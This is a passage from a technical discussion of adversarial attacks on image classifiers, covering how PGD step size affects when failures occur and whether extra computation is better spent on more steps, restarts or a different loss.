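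The success of steps to failure is less surprising given that its distribution includes the images that never fail, whose share is the model's accuracy under that single run. The distribution adds the timing of failures, which depends on the attack's settings. Durgule's steps were ε/4 long, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the box needs eight steps to reach the other. A late failure may reflect this distance as well as resistance to the attack. The failures he records at step 0 come after one short step from a random point, so they are not the images that FGSM would break.

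### More steps, more restarts or another loss

More steps are worthwhile if additional images are still being misclassified near the end of the run. Counting these images is a more direct check than tracking the average loss, because a few images can cross the decision boundary without changing the average much. Durgule found that the loss levelled off before the 20th step at both budgets, but that alone is not enough reason to stop.

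If more steps no longer produce new misclassifications, it makes sense to use further computation on restarts, provided the runs end at different points. If all runs stall for the same reason, such as gradients rounding to zero, most additional restarts will stall too.

Changing the loss is worth trying before adding steps or restarts, because it can help without more steps, as it did in the 100-step attacks of Yu and colleagues. None of these studies divided a fixed number of gradient computations among steps, restarts and losses on the same networks, so the best division is unknown. No attack in AttackBench matched the lowest curve on every network, which suggests saving some of the computation for a different attack.
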